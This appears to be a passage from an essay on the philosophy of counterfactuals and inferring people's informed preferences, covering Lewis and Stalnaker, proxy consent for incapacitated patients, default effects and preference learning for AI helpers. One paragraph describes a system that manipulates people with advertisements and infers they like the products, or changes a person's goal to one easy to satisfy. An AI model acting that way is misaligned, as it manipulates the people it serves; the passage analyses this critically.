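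Stalnaker assumed that one situation is always more similar to the actual one than the rest, while Lewis allowed ties. The usual example, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, concerns the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? Neither change is smaller than the other. Lewis counted a "would" claim as true only if it holds in all the most similar situations, so on his account both "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Verdi would have been French" are false.

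According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, Stalnaker replied that similarity between possible worlds is vague and can be made precise in more than one way. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian on one precise version and Verdi would have been French on another, so neither claim is determinately true. But at least one of the claims is true on every version, so it is determinately true that either Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French.

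The dispute matters to anyone deciding for someone else. Suppose a doctor says, "It isn't true that she would choose the operation if she could decide." On Stalnaker's view, it follows that she would not choose it if she could decide, but on Lewis's view it doesn't, because several situations in which she could decide may be equally similar to the actual one, and she may choose the operation in only some of them. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, agrees with Lewis that denying a whole conditional is different from denying its second half. Ordinary speech often fits Stalnaker's view, though. If someone says it isn't true that you would live if you ate that mushroom, you will conclude that you would die.

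### What to hold fixed about a person

Quine also asked what Caesar would have done if he had been in command during the Korean War. It seems right to say he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, and catapults if it is about his choice of weapons. Both imagined Caesars resemble the real one, so somebody has to decide which of his features to keep.

Idealising a person requires the same decision. Suppose a widow has always let her brother-in-law handle her money, and we want to know what she would do with her pension if she understood pensions. We could keep her habit of deferring to him, and she would do whatever he suggests. Or we could suppose that she deferred only because she didn't understand, and let her choose for herself. We can't decide by asking which imagined widow is more like the real one, since each keeps something that the other loses.

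Taken literally, similarity can also make the change too small. Lewis asked how long a one-inch line would be if it were longer than an inch. Whatever length we pick, a slightly shorter one is closer to the actual length. Asking what someone would want if she "knew more" has a similar problem, because the most similar situation in which the widow knows more is one where she has learned a single trivial fact, such as the colour of the pension office's carpet.

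Overall similarity would also favour whatever the person actually did. Kit Fine raised this kind of problem by imagining that President Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles. Most people would say that there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world in which a short circuit stops the missiles is far more similar to ours. The same problem arises for a man who stays in a dull job until he retires. If we imagine him better informed, the situations in which he still stays are more similar to his real life than those in which he leaves. A helper who relied on overall similarity would keep finding that people's volitions matched their decisions, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

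Lewis answered Fine in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity that matter. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature comes first, then keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance in later events counts for little or nothing. For the man in the dull job, this means leaving his life unchanged until shortly before the choice, introducing the information with as little disturbance as possible, and letting events continue from there. That removes the bias towards staying. But the information could arrive in a letter or in a conversation with an old friend, and Lewis's ranking doesn't determine which, or how long the man should then think about it.

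Some researchers avoid relying on similarity by using a causal model, a set of variables and equations that show what depends on what. To work out what would happen if Lonnie knew he was dehydrated, they would set the variable for his belief to "knows", disconnect it from its usual causes, and calculate the consequences. This makes the question much clearer if someone already has a good model of how Lonnie's beliefs affect his choices. They would still have to decide whether the model should include the order in which he learns things.

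### A hundred deliberations

Ines teaches chemistry in Lisbon, and a school in Toronto has offered her a job. We want to know what she would do if she were calm, knew all the relevant facts and had time to think. Suppose we can imagine this in 100 ways, all equally similar to the actual situation, which differ only in the order in which she learns the facts. She decides to move in 60 of them and to stay in 40.

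She ends every run with the same facts, but each fact affects how she interprets the next. If she first hears about the salary and the new laboratory, she may treat her mother's failing eyesight as a problem that flights home and a paid carer could solve. If she first hears about her mother, she may assume that she has to live nearby, and the salary may look like a bribe. This effect of order is called path dependence. Suppose also that she makes no mistake in any run, so we can't discard the 40 or the 60 as faulty.

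| Claim | Lewis | Stalnaker, with ties treated as indeterminate | Probabilistic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines would move. | False | Indeterminate | 0.6 |
| Ines would stay. | False | Indeterminate | 0.4 |
| Ines would move, or Ines would stay. | False | True | 1 |

Lewis can accept that Ines would choose one option or the other, since she chooses something in every run. The last row lists "false" for him because he denies that there is a particular option she would choose.

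Ordinary judgment gives the probabilistic reading some support. Most people say there is a 50 per cent chance that a fair coin would land heads if someone tossed it. By the same reasoning, it is 60 per cent likely that Ines would move and 40 per cent likely that she would stay. These add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no probability for Lewis's view that both claims are false. A follower of Lewis could reply that the 60 per cent is the probability that Ines moves given that she deliberates, not the probability that "Ines would move" is true. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2014) distinguishes these two probabilities, and the conditional one can be 60 per cent even if no "would" claim about Ines is true.

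The figure of 0.6 also depends on which runs we count. Ten facts can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so a real helper could only try a sample. If the helper tended to put facts about money first, more runs would end in Toronto.

On the defining reading, where a volition is whatever the idealised self would choose, Lewis's account implies that Ines has no volition about moving. On Stalnaker's account she has one, but nothing settles what it is. Neither account would justify a helper in buying her plane ticket on the grounds that she really wants to go. On the evidential reading, she might already want one option more than the other, and the order of the facts might be obscuring it. A helper who thought so would need other evidence of what she wants, because the runs alone can't show which group of them is misleading.

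### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky explains spread and muddle with a banana. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want one tomorrow, so that neither wanting it nor not wanting it is predictable, your volition has spread. The uncertainty may come from quantum randomness, from a cause that is already fixed but unknown to the helper, or from a calculation too long to carry out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain indignantly that you had wanted it if you didn't.

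The 60–40 split is what Yudkowsky calls spread, but it doesn't always mean that the question has no answer. Suppose the school has already posted its letter to Ines, with the salary on the first page. The order in which she will learn the facts is then partly settled, and there may be a definite answer that the helper can't work out. Yudkowsky's term covers both a missing answer and an unknown one. That makes sense for a machine that has to decide whether it can predict someone well enough to act, but less sense as a test of whether Ines has a volition. It is also hard to believe that the layout of a letter settles what she really wants, even if it settles what she will choose.

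Muddle can occur without any spread. Ines might conclude in all 100 runs that she would pine for Lisbon if she moved to Toronto and resent having turned Toronto down if she stayed. She would be perfectly predictable, but she would want neither option once she had it. In another example, from Yudkowsky, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty.

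Extrapolating a person's wish to be better can reduce spread or increase it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But someone unsure what kind of person to become may carry that uncertainty into hundreds of other decisions. Ines's choice might depend more on whether she wants to be a devoted daughter or an adventurous one than on which facts she hears first.

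### Whether most counterfactuals are false

Lewis would still call "Ines would move" false if 99 runs ended in moving and one in staying. Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that any chance of a different outcome makes a "would" claim false. If a coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails, it is false that it would land heads if tossed, because it might not. According to quantum physics, almost every event has some tiny chance of going differently, so Hájek thinks it is false even that he would come down if he jumped.

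The natural response is that a very high chance should be enough. Hájek shows that this leads to a contradiction:

1. Suppose that an outcome would happen whenever its chance would be at least 0.999999.
2. Imagine tossing a coin 100 million times, with a chance of 0.999999 of heads on each toss.
3. By step 1, the first toss would land heads, and so would the second, and so on for every toss.
4. If each toss would land heads, then all of them would.
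5. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about 4 in 10 to the power of 44, so the chance of at least one tail is far above 0.999999.
6. By step 1 again, the coin would not land heads every time, which contradicts step 4.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a longer series of tosses produces the same result. Hájek keeps step 4 and rejects step 1.

His argument doesn't depend only on chance. "If I were to jump" leaves open exactly how he jumps, and he argues that even in a deterministic world a few of the many possible ways would end strangely. This part matters more for volition, since "if she were calm, informed and deliberating" leaves far more open than "if I were to jump". A helper can remove some of the uncertainty by adding detail to the if-clause. For example, it may be almost certain that Ines would move if she heard about the salary first. *Kocurek on chance and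 would*, a discussion of one reply to Hájek, makes a similar point about coins: a toss has some chance of landing tails, but that chance is zero given that it lands heads. But the more detail the helper adds, the less the helper learns about Ines from the answer, because the helper has chosen the detail that decides it.

Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, replies to Hájek that there are basic facts about what would happen, which nothing else explains. There could then be a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, and about what Ines would choose. That fact would give her a volition about Toronto, but oddly, a woman exactly like her in brain, history and surroundings could have the opposite one. Stefánsson accepts that such facts are unobservable, so a helper could not check them.

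Others question the step from "might not" to "would not". Stalnaker took "she might stay" to express what the speaker doesn't know, much like "it might be raining". On that reading, the helper can be right to say that Ines might stay even if it is true that she would move. *'Might' Counterfactuals* (Eagle 2007) examines such sentences partly in the hope of countering arguments like Hájek's. Hájek replies that it sounds plainly wrong to say that a coin, if tossed, might land tails and would land heads.

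Hannes Leitgeb, another philosopher, accepts that a sufficiently high chance makes a "would" claim true, so he has to give up step 4. In practice, this means a helper can be justified in each of many actions and still probably have got at least one wrong. Suppose a helper acts on 100 of Ines's supposed volitions, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37 per cent.

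Hájek concedes that most everyday counterfactuals are fine to say, although he thinks they are false. So a helper can still say that Fred would choose box B if he knew the diamond was there. Fred might conceivably choose box A anyway, but no sensible helper would hesitate because of that. Hájek's argument therefore doesn't show that asking what people would choose is useless, but anyone who defines volition by a "would" claim needs to say how high a chance is enough, and 0.6 would be an odd threshold. On any of these views, a helper who flatly asserted that Ines would move would be claiming too much.

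### Patients who have never made a choice

Courts sometimes need a true claim about what a patient would choose before they let the patient die. Yujin Nagasawa, in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, argues that substituted judgment can't supply one in an important group of cases. He begins with Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who suffered severe brain damage during a hernia operation in 1979 and needed a respirator. Fox had said that removing a respirator was justified only if the patient was deeply unconscious and beyond hope.

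The trial judge asked what Fox would choose if he became competent for a moment. But a competent Fox would be conscious, and by his own rule the respirator should then stay on. In the earlier case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, the court had imagined her briefly lucid and aware that she would soon relapse. Imagining Fox this way doesn't settle his case either, since he might ask for more time in the hope of another miracle. Nagasawa proposes asking what a competent Fox would consent to for the actual, unconscious Fox. This adviser version of the question gives the answer that Fox's own remarks suggest.

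It doesn't work for John Storar. He was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months and was dying of bladder cancer. His mother asked a court to stop his blood transfusions, and the trial judge agreed that this would be his preference if he could decide. Nagasawa gives three reasons why nobody could establish that:

1. We don't know what the most similar situation with a competent Storar would be like, or even whether it would need different laws of nature.
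2. Storar had never made a reasoned decision, so there is no evidence of how he would make one.
3. Two situations might tie for most similar, with Storar agreeing to stop the transfusions in one and refusing in the other.

New York's Court of Appeals also thought the question unrealistic, citing an expert who compared it to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Nagasawa rejects the reply that any competent person would have stopped the transfusions, because competent people disagreed about the case. We also can't assume that a competent Storar would have been an average man. Nagasawa concludes that substituted judgment fails for everyone who has never been competent, including babies and small children.

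The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because they concern what we can know. We don't have to identify the most similar situation if Storar would choose the same thing in every plausible one. For example, we could be fairly confident that he would accept a painless drug that stopped his bleeding without side effects, whatever had made him competent. The real choice was harder because it required weighing a few more months of life against pain, and people with different temperaments weigh those differently. Making Storar competent would mean giving him a temperament for such decisions, and his life offers little evidence of which one.

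The third reason applies to more people than Nagasawa's conclusion does. Quinlan was competent until she was 21, but she had never said what she would want. She might have been as evenly divided as Ines. Ties are less likely for someone who was once competent, since more about the person can be held fixed, but they are still possible.

Nagasawa notes that on Lewis's account a tie makes it false, not indeterminate, that Storar would have wanted the transfusions stopped, so the judge could not have used that claim to justify stopping them. But a tie would make it equally false that he would have wanted them to continue. Whichever side had to prove what he would have wanted would therefore lose, and his volition would play no part in the outcome. Courts can turn to his best interests instead, but Nagasawa warns that this creates a new problem when it is unclear which standard applies and the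 two give opposite answers.

### Acting without a single answer

If Ines's runs went on for longer, they might converge or drift further apart. In the runs where she first heard about the salary, she might eventually give her mother's eyesight more weight, and in the others she might give it less, until all 100 agreed. People do sometimes recover from a first impression, and researchers can test this by varying the order in which people receive information. But the runs could also drift further apart as each decision about what to read or whom to talk to led to another. Even agreement wouldn't always be reassuring, because all 100 runs might end with Ines addicted to the same thing.

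A helper could instead act only on what nearly all the runs share. Perhaps in 98 of them Ines wants to keep her flat for the first year, and in 97 she wants someone to check on her mother each week. The helper could arrange both without deciding about Toronto. This response fits Stalnaker's account, on which a claim is determinately true if it holds however we break the ties.

Ruling out every option that a person would rarely choose can leave her with none. Suppose that we imagine Ines deliberating 100 times, and she wants to move every time, but to a different town. A helper who ruled out every option that she passed over in 99 per cent of these runs would rule out all the towns. Similarly, each ticket in a lottery will probably lose, but one must win. The helper would do better to count only the runs in which she objects to a town, since preferring Toronto to Montreal doesn't mean that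 she would mind living in Montreal.

Yudkowsky would demand much more predictability before an AI acted on an extrapolated wish to do something positive than before it acted on one to prevent something. He thinks an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, might not justify urging people to eat it now, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. He was writing about humanity's combined wishes, but the rule also makes sense for one person's runs. If Ines was horrified in 30 of them to find that the helper had sold her flat, that would be a good reason not to sell it, even if she was mildly pleased in the other 70.

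The remaining response is to keep Ines's options open until she decides. Yudkowsky recommends this where the future course of humanity is unpredictable, and wants a young AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way if it meets too much spread or muddle. Ines's helper could ask the school for another month, or find a tenant for her flat so she doesn't have to sell it. Once she decides, the helper no longer needs the imagined runs to settle whether she should go, though she might have decided differently on another day.

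But waiting isn't always neutral. If the offer expires on Friday, a helper who does nothing has in effect chosen Lisbon for her. The helper could tell her about the deadline and how evenly the runs were divided, though hearing that 60 of them ended in Toronto might influence her. Storar's mother couldn't leave the decision to him, because he was never going to decide, and someone else was deciding for him each day the transfusions continued.

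## What a person's actual choices can show

A helper who wants to know Ines's volition usually has only a record of what she did choose, often while tired, misinformed or in a hurry. To infer her volition from that record, the helper needs a theory of how she makes mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A helper who assumed that people mostly do what they want would take each cigarette as further evidence that he wants to smoke. The helper would predict his behaviour very well but misunderstand what he wants.

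### Choices that follow the default

Error is easiest to detect when people's choices change with something that shouldn't matter to them. Suppose a company offers its staff two pension funds, A and B, and puts anyone who doesn't fill in a form into the default fund. When A is the default, 70 per cent of staff end up in A, but when B is the default, only 40 per cent do. These figures can't both be the share of staff who prefer A.

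The economists Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020, show what follows from such figures on four assumptions:

1. Which fund is the default makes no difference to which fund anyone prefers.
2. The staff who face one default are like the staff who face the other, as they would be if the company assigned them at random.
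3. Anyone who would choose the same fund under either default prefers that fund.
4. Nobody chooses a fund because it isn't the default.

The 40 per cent who choose A when B is the default would then choose A under either default, and 30 per cent would always choose B. The remaining 30 per cent choose whichever option is the default. Of the 70 per cent who choose consistently, about 57 per cent (40 ÷ 70) prefer A. In general, if *a* is the share who choose A when B is the default, and *b* is the share who choose A when A is the default, the share of consistent choosers who prefer A is *a* ÷ (*a* + 1 − *b*).

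We can't tell from the figures what the followers prefer. If they all prefer B, 40 per cent of the whole staff prefer A, and if they all prefer A, 70 per cent do. The estimate that 57 per cent of the whole staff prefer A assumes that the followers have the same preferences as everyone else. They may not, since people who care little about pensions or find the form confusing are more likely to keep the default.

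Goldin and Reck tested this with records from an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. When employees had to sign up, 49 per cent joined, and when they had to opt out, 86 per cent stayed in. On the four assumptions, about 63 per cent of employees were consistent, and 78 per cent of those preferred to be in the plan. But the groups that the default influenced least also tended to have the strongest preference for joining, so the followers probably differed from the consistent employees. By matching followers to consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71 per cent of followers preferred to join. When they changed only their theory of why people follow defaults, and assumed that people do so when they have too little to gain from switching, the estimate from the same records fell to 56 per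 cent.

The fourth assumption also matters. Suppose that 30 per cent of the staff in the first example always reject the default, 60 per cent always accept it, and 10 per cent always choose A. The company would still see 70 per cent in A under one default and 40 per cent under the other, though only 10 per cent of staff would choose the same option under both. Without the fourth assumption, the share of staff who prefer A could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent.

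The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults. Some employees may refuse to join a pension plan whichever default the company sets, because they give too much weight to this month's pay. Goldin and Reck's method would count their refusal as a real preference. The method can correct only for errors that vary with something the researcher observes.

A researcher can learn about followers, the people who go along with whatever the default is, by making some of them less dependent on it. In an invented example of Goldin and Reck's, 40 per cent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out, so 25 per cent are followers. If a simpler form changes these figures to 45 and 50 per cent, only 5 per cent are still followers, and the other 20 per cent now make the same choice under either default. A quarter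 of that 20 per cent want to share their data, compared with 53 per cent of the people who were consistent all along, so it would have been badly wrong to assume that followers resemble the rest.

All this describes groups better than individuals. If the assumptions hold, an employee who rejected the default has shown what she prefers, but one who accepted it might have done so only because it was the default, or might have chosen that fund anyway.

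### Working backwards from a person's biases

A helper can learn about one person by modelling her biases directly. Evans and colleagues describe a large set of imaginary people who differ in what they value, what they believe, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own impatience, and how randomly they act. They then calculate how likely each imaginary person would be to do what the real person did, and give more weight to those who would be more likely to do it.

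Their model of impatience divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. If we count the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so an impatient person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues apply this to two women walking to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth expects to be tempted and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both may value lunch at the café more than a doughnut. In another case, someone eats doughnuts on two days and on the third takes the long way round to the café. Under a model that allows only for random mistakes, the inference is that she prefers doughnuts and that the third day was a mistake. A model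 that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone trying to avoid the shop.

When the researchers showed 50 people the same three days, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that is hardly distinguishable from an even split, and a helper should not do much on the basis of 0.59 either. There are other explanations for the detour. Some people who saw a similar walk suggested that the woman had been heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. More observations might show whether she knew the noodle shop was closed, which would help to separate these explanations.

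Her choices alone can't show that the doughnuts were the mistake, though. The equations describe a person who values things differently when they are close. Evans and colleagues treat her undiscounted values as her preferences, but Goldin and Reck note that one can judge a person's welfare by either her short-term or long-term view. Someone who thinks people plan their lives too austerely could see the detour as the mistake. The smoker is an easier case because he says he wishes to quit, but his statement is evidence in addition to his choices about smoking.

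AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system on people's judgments of its answers. Some methods lower the weight of every judgment made in a situation where people tend to be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this also discards the judgments of people who avoided the bias. A helper that ignored everything people did near a doughnut shop would likewise throw out Beth's detour, the best evidence of what she wants.

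### When behaviour fits any goal

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a helper could learn without making that choice. They divide a person into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The helper sees only the behaviour that the goal and planner produce together. To make the helper's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

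Even then, the helper can't work out the goal. Fred's choice of box A fits all of these readings:

| Reading | Fred's goal | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational pursuit of a goal | To take box A | He always does what serves his goal best. |
| Perfectly mistaken pursuit of the opposite goal | To avoid box A | He always does what serves his goal worst. |
| No goal | None | He takes box A regardless. |

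We can extend each reading to the rest of Fred's life. For the first, we give him one point for whatever he does in each situation and nothing for anything else, and suppose that he is trying to score points. For the second, we take away a point for whatever he does, and suppose that he always picks the lowest score. Both readings then predict the same behaviour as the ordinary explanation, that Fred wants the diamond and is wrong about where it is. Watching him for longer doesn't help to decide between them, since the helper already knows everything he would do.

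The obvious response is that these readings are far-fetched and that we should prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits Fred's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour.
2. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
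3. Each of the three readings needs only that description and a short extra instruction, such as "he wants whatever he does".
4. So the three readings are about as simple as an explanation can be.
5. A reasonable explanation also has to specify Fred's biases, so it is probably longer.

A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the far-fetched readings over the reasonable one. It also can't distinguish the reasonable one from its mirror image. If Fred loves his children and looks after them with a few ordinary lapses, his behaviour can be explained just as well by saying that he hates them and plans in exactly the reverse way. This second explanation is hardly any longer, because it only adds a couple of minus signs.

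The fifth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include the size of every such effect. The fourth step depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation was a single character long, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But the mirror image doesn't rely on the fifth step, and in any ordinary language it is nearly as simple as the original.

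Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever a helper does, Fred could have a goal for which the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible failure.

A helper might do better by examining the reasoning behind a person's choices. Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob, who is betting very confidently, and she calls with a strong hand. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think, from his manner, that she will probably lose. If she were a computer program, we could read which calculation she had made, provided we knew what its variables stood for. Nobody can yet read a human brain in that way. In practice we would watch how she played when she knew Bob's cards, but that relies on assumptions about how people pursue their goals.

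### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Two assumptions would help a lot in working out what Fred wants. The first is that he usually gets what he wants when the choice is easy and he can see everything. This rules out the possibilities that he always does the opposite of what he wants or that he wants nothing. The second is that his goals don't change just because his information does. If he takes box B as soon as someone opens both lids, he presumably wanted the diamond when the lids were shut. Without the second assumption, a helper could say that he wants box A when the lids are shut and box B when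 they are open. Goldin and Reck's first assumption about defaults serves the same purpose.

These assumptions are sensible, but Fred's behaviour doesn't establish them. Gabriel (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that studying what people do can't settle what an AI ought to do, because people could be mistaken, and someone still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from. Assumptions that suit Fred may also be wrong about the alcoholic, who keeps drinking even when he clearly understands the choice and its consequences.

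Another way to separate a person's goals from their errors is to study people in tasks where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. Researchers can use such tasks to learn how a person errs, then allow for the same errors where the goal is unknown. This is the most practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann so far. But someone still has to specify the goal in the first tasks, and the method works only if the errors carry over. Errors in driving, for example, tell us little about the errors the same person might make in judging a marriage.

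Other recent work shows that some ambiguity would remain even if people made no systematic mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions, *r* and *r*′, lead to the same behaviour whenever

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*).

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is the action, *s*′ is the situation it leads to, β is the discount on future rewards, E is the average over what might happen next, and *h* is any function. The effect is like paying a traveller a bonus when she arrives in each town and taking it back when she leaves. The bonuses cancel out, so her best route stays the same, and we couldn't tell whether she was getting them however long we watched her.

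The ambiguity is harmless as long as her world stays the same. But if a bridge closed, someone who had inferred the wrong reward function might send her down the wrong road. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing perfectly rational people in enough different environments would remove this kind of ambiguity, but might not remove the kind they describe.

There is also a trade-off between inferring goals and inferring beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can infer a player's beliefs about a game more easily if they assume she wants to win. Alternatively, they can recover the rest of her rewards if they fix enough of them in advance. The helper may know neither Fred's goal nor his beliefs, so if Fred chooses box A, the helper can't tell whether he thinks the diamond is there or just likes that box.

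Knowing someone's beliefs may not be enough to tell what they want either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who judges an AI's work by what she believes it did. Even if the helper knows exactly how she forms those beliefs, her feedback may fit more than one goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, and examines the range of actions the agent might take when its situation changes. Giving Fred new information changes his situation, so his past choices may be consistent with several things he could do next.

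A helper could accept that several goals fit a person's choices and act cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action that does best under the worst of the goals that the evidence allows. If a woman might prefer either tea or coffee, but certainly hates having nothing to drink, the helper can bring her either. The approach is much less useful if the remaining goals include opposites. A helper who seriously thought that Fred might want to harm his children could find no action that served both that goal and its opposite. So the helper still has to use normative assumptions to rule out the opposite goal first.

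### Looking for an inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt our assumption so far that there is something for a helper to recover once it has removed a person's errors. They object to economists who "purify" people's preferences by working out what those people would have chosen without mistakes. In their view, these economists picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and never explain how that agent forms its preferences.

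Infante and colleagues begin with an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and then said how much money they would accept for it, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with the same things, yet the median value was $7.12 for the students who already had a mug and $3.12 for the others. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Infante and colleagues contrast this with people who pay too much for electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Calling that a mistake is reasonable because the electricity is identical and everyone would rather pay less for it, but there is no similar basis for deciding the right price of a mug.

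Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every fact that anyone has published. They ask whether the cake's position would stop affecting him, and it isn't obvious that it would. He might see the cake first, feel like having some, and make no error of fact or logic in taking it. If so, making Joe calm, informed and deliberate wouldn't give him one settled preference about cake.

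The same doubt applies to decisions about patients. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey were inconsistent. The doctor would use the answers to estimate how far the patient exaggerates losses and misjudges probabilities, then calculate what she would want without those biases. This would give the doctor a definite answer, but a patient who minds losing her sight more than she would have valued gaining it may not be making a mistake, and the corrected preferences might be ones she never had.

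The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues also criticise, thinks of a preference as a judgment that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. On this view, Joe makes a mistake if the cake's position sways him, because he wouldn't count it as a reason. That seems right, but Joe could agree that the position is no reason to choose cake and still have no better reason to choose fruit. In their reply to Hausman, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

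*The econ within or the econ above* offers another defence, which separates procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). A helper who relies on structural rationality can look for a coherent version of Joe's preferences without supposing that a hidden reasoner produced them. This avoids the implausible psychology, but coherence alone doesn't determine which version to choose. A student could coherently value the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or $5 in both settings, much as Francene could rank her three cities in several consistent ways.

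A third reply is to claim less about what people want. The economists Bernheim and Rangel suggest setting aside choices that people made while their reasoning was impaired, then relying only on preferences that stay the same across the remaining situations. Goldin and Reck's figures are also compatible with this approach. If the 30 per cent who follow the default have no real preference between the funds, there are no preferences to find beyond those of the consistent choosers, 57 per cent of whom prefer A. The helper no longer has to assume an inner rational agent, but can't tell the people who follow the default which fund they want.

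### Preferences that form during the asking

If a person has no preference yet, the helper's question may create one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences when someone asks about them. Their answers can depend on whether the researcher asks them to choose between two things, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people also tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference influences how it forms.

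Suppose a helper asks Ines whether she would rather live in Lisbon or Toronto, and she says Toronto without much thought. She may then start to imagine herself there, and give the same answer more firmly the next week. The helper could easily mistake the firmer answer for confirmation. Researchers can check for such effects by putting the question to different people in different ways, but nobody can run that check on Ines alone, because her first answer may affect her later ones.

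The danger is greater when the helper benefits from the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and infers that they really like the products. They also show that a system trying to satisfy an uncertain goal may expect to do better by changing the person's goal to one that is easy to satisfy, as in Yudkowsky's example of the programmer who comes to want iron atoms. Recognizing this as manipulation requires knowing what the person wanted before, which is what the helper was trying to infer.

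But not every preference is so easily created. Kanwal and Tran themselves distinguish passing wants from longer-term goals, commitments and values, and cite evidence that people often keep the same goals while changing how they pursue them. Moving the cake to the front of the counter may change what Joe eats for lunch, but it won't make him want food poisoning. And a preference that began with a question can still become important. If a leading question first prompted Ines to move to Toronto, and she has since built a life there, it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really want to stay.

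A helper can also ask a question in more than one way and act where the answers agree. Suppose someone values a mug at $3.12 when asked one way and $7.12 when asked another. If a shop sells it for $2, the helper can buy it for her, since both values are above the price. If it costs $5, the helper can't tell from her answers whether she would want it.

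## How accurately informed choices can be predicted

Nobody can interview an idealised version of a person, so nobody can directly check whether a helper has predicted its choice correctly. Researchers instead score predictions against something they can observe, such as a patient's answers to a questionnaire or a voter's opinions after a weekend of discussion. Some predictions score well, but often a helper who knew almost nothing about the person would have scored nearly as well.

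### Relatives guessing for patients

Most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually the next of kin, when a patient can't make decisions and hasn't named anyone to make them. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies on how well surrogates know what patients want. Each study asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in various imagined situations, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. For example, patients were asked whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped after a stroke had left them in a coma for months with little hope of waking. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 answers, the surrogates guessed correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

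A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71 per cent. The middle half of its results fell between 64 and 75 per cent.

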